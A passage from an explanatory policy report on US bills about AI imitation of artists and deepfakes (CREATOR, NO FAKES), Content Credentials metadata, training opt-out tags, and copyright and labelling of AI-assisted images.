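If the seller posts the pictures for free, FAIR does not apply unless the posts bring another commercial benefit. The CREATOR Act might still apply, because it defines public distribution to include posting online "whether for sale or otherwise". The illustrator could seek an injunction and compensation for actual losses, but both ranges of statutory damages require commercial exploitation. Adobe says in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* that the bill does not restrict fan work, but its text has no exemption for fan work.

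If a developer built and marketed a model to imitate the illustrator, the CREATOR Act would go well beyond FAIR by letting her sue the developer. She would have to prove that the developer both built the model for that purpose and promoted it that way, so a developer who advertised the same model only as a tool for "storybook art" would probably not be liable. In Adobe's own example, an AI platform approached the illustrator Fabiola Lara with AI images imitating her work to show what its technology could do. Her claim would be uncertain, because she might have to persuade a court that a sales pitch to her counted as commercial exploitation.

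Both proposals would allow someone to paint in the illustrator's style by hand and sell the prints, although trademark law might apply if buyers thought the work was hers. She could lose the same sales to the painter as to the AI user. According to Meyer's account of Rao's post, the reason for treating them differently is that close imitation used to take skill and time, which limited how much of it anyone could produce.

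### The NO FAKES Act and the status of both bills

A different bill, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), addresses the harms that Sag and Harleston described. Coons and Blackburn prepared it as a substitute text for S. 4591. It would give every individual a right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, but it would not cover a picture in an illustrator's style. Someone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica public could be liable even if they did not seek to profit, so the bill would cover the student's deepfake of a classmate.

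The NO FAKES Act is also stricter with toolmakers. A company could be liable for releasing a product designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of a specific person, even if it never advertised that purpose. People could not sign away their NO FAKES right during their lifetime, only license it for up to ten years at a time, whereas an artist could sign away the CREATOR Act right permanently.

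The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The vote was unanimous and sent the bill to the full Senate (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). House members had introduced a companion bill in May, the *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). On November 21, lawmakers were still debating the proposal and its effect on free speech (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

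The CREATOR Act has made less progress. It went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and Net Influencer's *Bipartisan Bill Would Grant Artists Federal Protection Against AI Style Impersonation* reported that month that the committee had not scheduled it for consideration. No hearing or vote appears to have followed. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, suggests that the next Congress might be the first to take up comprehensive legislation on AI and copyright.

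## Metadata for refusing training, giving credit and proving authorship

A right against imitation would help artists only after someone had copied them. Rao also wanted artists to be able to protect their work before publishing it, using Content Credentials, signed metadata that records who made a file and how. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote these credentials. A separate body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the open standard for them.

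Rao proposed four uses for the technology: letting artists refuse AI training, crediting them, showing which parts of an image a person made, and helping the public recognise deepfakes. One file can carry the information for all four, but different people have to act on it. For example, AI developers have to obey a refusal for it to have any effect, and platforms have to leave the credit in the file.

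### How Content Credentials work

Suppose an illustrator exports a picture from an editing program that supports Content Credentials.

1. The program writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. These can cover the tools she used and the edits she made, and they mark any step that an AI system performed. They can also list "ingredients", such as a photograph she pasted in or a prompt she typed.
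2. The program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash in one of the assertions, which ties the record to that exact file.
3. The program signs the record with a private cryptographic key. The key belongs to the software, not to the illustrator, and a certificate identifies whoever is responsible for it.
4. The program usually embeds the signed record in the image file. It can also add a timestamp from an independent service, which shows that the picture and the record existed by then.

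A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If all three checks pass, the viewer knows that nobody has changed the picture or the record since the program signed it. According to C2PA (2025), Content Credentials do not indicate whether the record is true.

Social media platforms often resize or compress uploaded pictures, which alters the file so that the hash no longer matches. Platforms that don't support the standard may also remove the record. The metadata is "cryptographically secure but easily stripped", according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*.

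A lost record can be recovered if the illustrator's software took the optional step of saving a copy in an online repository. The software can also hide an invisible watermark in the picture, which other software can use to find the copy. If there is no watermark, software can search with a fingerprint, a code calculated from the picture's content. Fingerprints find near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. An AI developer collecting billions of images would have to run the search on every picture that arrived without a tag.

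### What Rao asked for on training

In his written statement, Rao proposed a "Do Not Train" tag inside Content Credentials. A crawler, a program that collects material from the web, could recognise the tag and leave the work out of a training dataset.

Coons asked whether Congress should require this. Rao replied that Congress could "mandate the carrying of a tag like that" wherever the content goes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Such a rule would stop platforms from deleting the tag, but an AI developer could still ignore it and train on the image. Rao said only that "industry and Government support" could ensure that crawlers respected the tag. In the written statement, Rao also asked for "provenance requirements" covering everyone who makes, uses or distributes content. Those requirements could apply to AI developers, but Rao did not explicitly ask that developers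 be required to obey the tag.

The Fox Business headline *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI* went further than Rao did, although the article quoted his testimony accurately. A right to block training would let artists take legal action against developers who ignored a refusal. Rao did not propose such a right. He left it to the courts or Congress to decide whether training is fair use, which permits copying even when the owner objects. If training is fair use, a metadata tag refusing it is only a request unless Congress gives the tag legal force.

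### Objections to opting out

An opt-in system bars a developer from using a work until its owner agrees, while an opt-out system requires the owner to learn about the training, work out how to object and do it in time. Harleston pointed out that it is hard to opt out "if you don't know what has been opted in". Tillis compared finding out what a model contains to taking the roll in a dark classroom.

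Brooks said that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion respected robots.txt files, the standard way for a website to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Ortiz asked what would happen to artists who did not know how to write one. The Copyright Alliance called robots.txt a blunt tool because blocking crawlers can also remove an artist's site from search results. That objection is weaker where an AI company uses a separate crawler, because a site can block it and still allow search engines. But many artists post their work on sites they do not control, so they cannot edit the robots.txt file themselves.

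A tag in the file avoids some of these problems because it can stay with the picture as it moves from site to site. It doesn't help with untagged copies already online or a screenshot that a fan posts.

Ortiz also objected that a trained model cannot unlearn its training data. The model's weights blend the influence of millions of pictures, so a developer cannot simply delete one artist's share. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. Ortiz said that experts considered the existing methods useless.

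Padilla pressed Brooks on how unlearning would work technically, and warned that handling hundreds or thousands of requests a day would quickly become "overwhelming and unfeasible". Stability removed opted-out works from its data and used the new dataset for later models, but Brooks did not claim that the company could make a model unlearn them. Stability trained some of the later models from scratch, but others were adjusted versions of an older model and might keep what that model had learned.

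Brooks's figure of 160 million images therefore counts the opt-out requests Stability had received, not the works it had removed from a model. The company was still incorporating those requests into upcoming training. It had also released its models for anyone to download and customise, so leaving a picture out of the next version would not affect copies of the old one.

Brooks argued that opt-outs are practical at this scale if software can read them, and cited the European Union's rule that they be machine-readable. When Coons later asked how an opt-in requirement would affect Stability's business, Brooks talked about the use of people's likenesses instead.

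Sag also saw merit in the EU's approach, which lets owners opt out of commercial text and data mining but not of mining by researchers at recognised institutions. Those researchers can mine even if a contract forbids it, a rule Sag could not imagine Congress adopting.

### Whether developers obey the tag

Rao told the Senate that the C2PA standard included Do Not Train, but it no longer does. In March 2024, Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol told a web standards mailing list that a new group had taken over the training preference and that nothing had changed technically (Rosenthol, 2024). In January 2026, after an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", meaning opt-outs from text and data mining, C2PA clarified that its specification contained no standard assertion of this kind. It said the subject was outside its scope, although others could add their own assertions (C2PA, 2026).

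The replacement, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), is more precise than Rao's tag. It lets an artist set separate rules for data mining, training generative AI, training other AI and feeding the work into an existing model. The artist can mark each use as allowed, not allowed or "constrained", which a developer should treat as a refusal unless the artist has given more information. An illustrator could let a company use her pictures to train software that recognises objects, but not software that generates images.

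There is little sign that major developers check for these preferences. In September 2025, Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference* listed only two supporters, Firefly and Spawning, a company that collects opt-outs. Firefly's support does little to limit training, since Adobe says it uses only authorised content, but it also applies when people want to use a tagged picture as a style reference. Earlier that year, Creative Bloq's *The new Content Authenticity web app launches at Adobe MAX London* quoted an Adobe representative describing the setting as a preference that "over time, we think will be respected".

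When Adobe announced its web app for adding Content Credentials in October 2024, it said that work tagged to opt out of AI training could not go to Adobe Stock, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Pushes Content Authenticity Forward With a Free Web App* (2024). Illustrators who relied on Stock for income therefore could not use the tag to keep the pictures they sold there out of Firefly's training data.

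Few publishers use the preference either. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, found it on one of 502 publishers' sites, according to its *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*. That site was the IPTC's own, where four images carried the preference. The survey does not cover artists' own portfolios, and publishers may prefer to block crawlers with robots.txt. Still, developers have little reason to build software that looks for such a rarely used tag.

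According to Adobe, the Content Authenticity Initiative had 1,500 members when Rao testified and now has more than 6,000. That shows wide interest in the technology, but joining does not commit a company to obeying a training preference.

No federal law requires AI developers to obey the tag. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill that Blackburn and two colleagues introduced in 2024, would ban AI training on work that carries provenance information unless the owner consents, which is closer to the right in the Fox headline. Congress has not passed it. The EU's AI Act goes further than US law by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting machine-readable opt-outs, but it does not name Adobe's tag as one they must recognise.

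### Credit for artists

Rao was firmer about credit than about training. In his written statement, he asked Congress to require every platform that receives an artist's attribution to keep it, and in later answers he added that platforms should display it.

According to C2PA's guide to the technology, the core C2PA standard records a file's history and leaves its creator's identity to extensions. The illustrator's name is therefore optional. If she leaves it out, a platform could preserve her Content Credentials in full without crediting her.

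Copyright law already forbids removing authors' names from their work, but only if the person removing them knows, or has reason to know, that this will encourage or hide infringement. In Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018), photographers sued a company whose software had stripped metadata from their pictures of houses. They lost because they could not show that the company had the required knowledge. A platform that deletes metadata while automatically resizing pictures could make the same defence. Under the rule Rao proposed, artists would not have to prove what the platform knew.

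### Copyright in AI-assisted work

In Rao's example, an artist uses AI to generate an image of a cat driving through the desert, which might not qualify for copyright on its own. The artist then uses ordinary editing tools to change the car's colour, add mountains and put a second cat in the passenger seat. In another version, the artist makes the picture without AI, then uses an AI tool only to replace a cactus with a tree. Rao argued that copyright should protect the human contribution in both cases, but that the artist would need to prove which parts a human made.

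This matched the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, which Rao endorsed. Harleston also thought the Office had struck roughly the right balance. He said that a song with an AI-generated section should have copyright as a whole, but anyone could sample the AI section alone.

The Office confirmed this approach in a January 2025 report on copyrightability. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to count as its authors, at least with the technology then available. People can still own what they add, creative changes they make to AI output, and an original selection or arrangement of generated material. They also keep the rights in their own work where it remains perceptible in the result.

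On that approach, the artist would own the hand-drawn mountains and second cat, but anyone could copy the original cat and car. Changing the car's colour alone would probably not be enough for copyright, because the Office does not register mere variations in colouring. In the cactus example, the artist would own everything except the new tree.

In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the leading court decision, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author, the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. Jason Allen's 2024 lawsuit raises that question more directly. It challenges the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that Allen says he refined through more than 600 prompts. Rao had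 allowed for such a claim, writing that prompts might one day become precise enough to count as expression.

Content Credentials could help an artist show which tool made which change. They are weaker evidence against someone trying to deceive. Nemecek, He and colleagues showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) that an image can have a valid credential attributing it to a human while its pixels contain a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Software that checks only the credential would miss the contradiction. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues argue more generally in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that the C2PA specifications fall short. An artist in a serious dispute would be wise to keep sketches and working files as well.

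### Labels and deepfakes

Tillis cited a survey in which nearly 80% of consumers wanted companies to disclose the use of AI, and no witness disagreed when he asked. Rao said that Firefly labelled its images as AI-generated by default, but he expected most pictures to become a mixture of human and AI work. He said it would then be unclear "what are you disclosing when you disclose that".

A simple "made with AI" label would treat the artist who replaced one cactus the same as someone who typed a single prompt. Rao proposed recording the human and AI parts separately. Sag agreed with the principle of disclosure but foresaw similar problems with text, such as an essay that a writer had polished with ChatGPT.

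For deepfakes, a missing label is a bigger problem than a mixed picture. Someone who wants to deceive people can use a tool that adds no Content Credentials, or strip them out. In C2PA's guide, the answer to whether people should distrust media without them is "Maybe". The technology is more useful to honest publishers, and Rao told Klobuchar that local newspapers needed a way to prove their pictures were real. Few publishers seem to use it so far. In a survey that ran to July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found Content Credentials in 15 of 6,845 images from publishers' sites. It did not establish whether the publishers had removed the metadata or never added it.

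Social media platforms have made some progress on labelling AI images. In its first audit, in October 2025, the publication Indicator uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to five platforms, which correctly labelled 169. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105.

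These audits measured the labels that users saw, so they do not show how often platforms delete the metadata. Some failures had causes other than deletion. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the older format that Meta's AI tool used, while Instagram appeared to read the older format but not C2PA. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the more complex C2PA records in Google's images. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its AI tool did not appear to add Content Credentials.

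A California law passed in October 2025 partly adopts the rule Rao wanted for platforms. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must tell users about standard provenance data in posted files and must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. The ban on stripping covers data about the system or device that made a file, but not data that identifies a person. The law should therefore help viewers recognise AI images, but it may not stop platforms from removing the illustrator's name.
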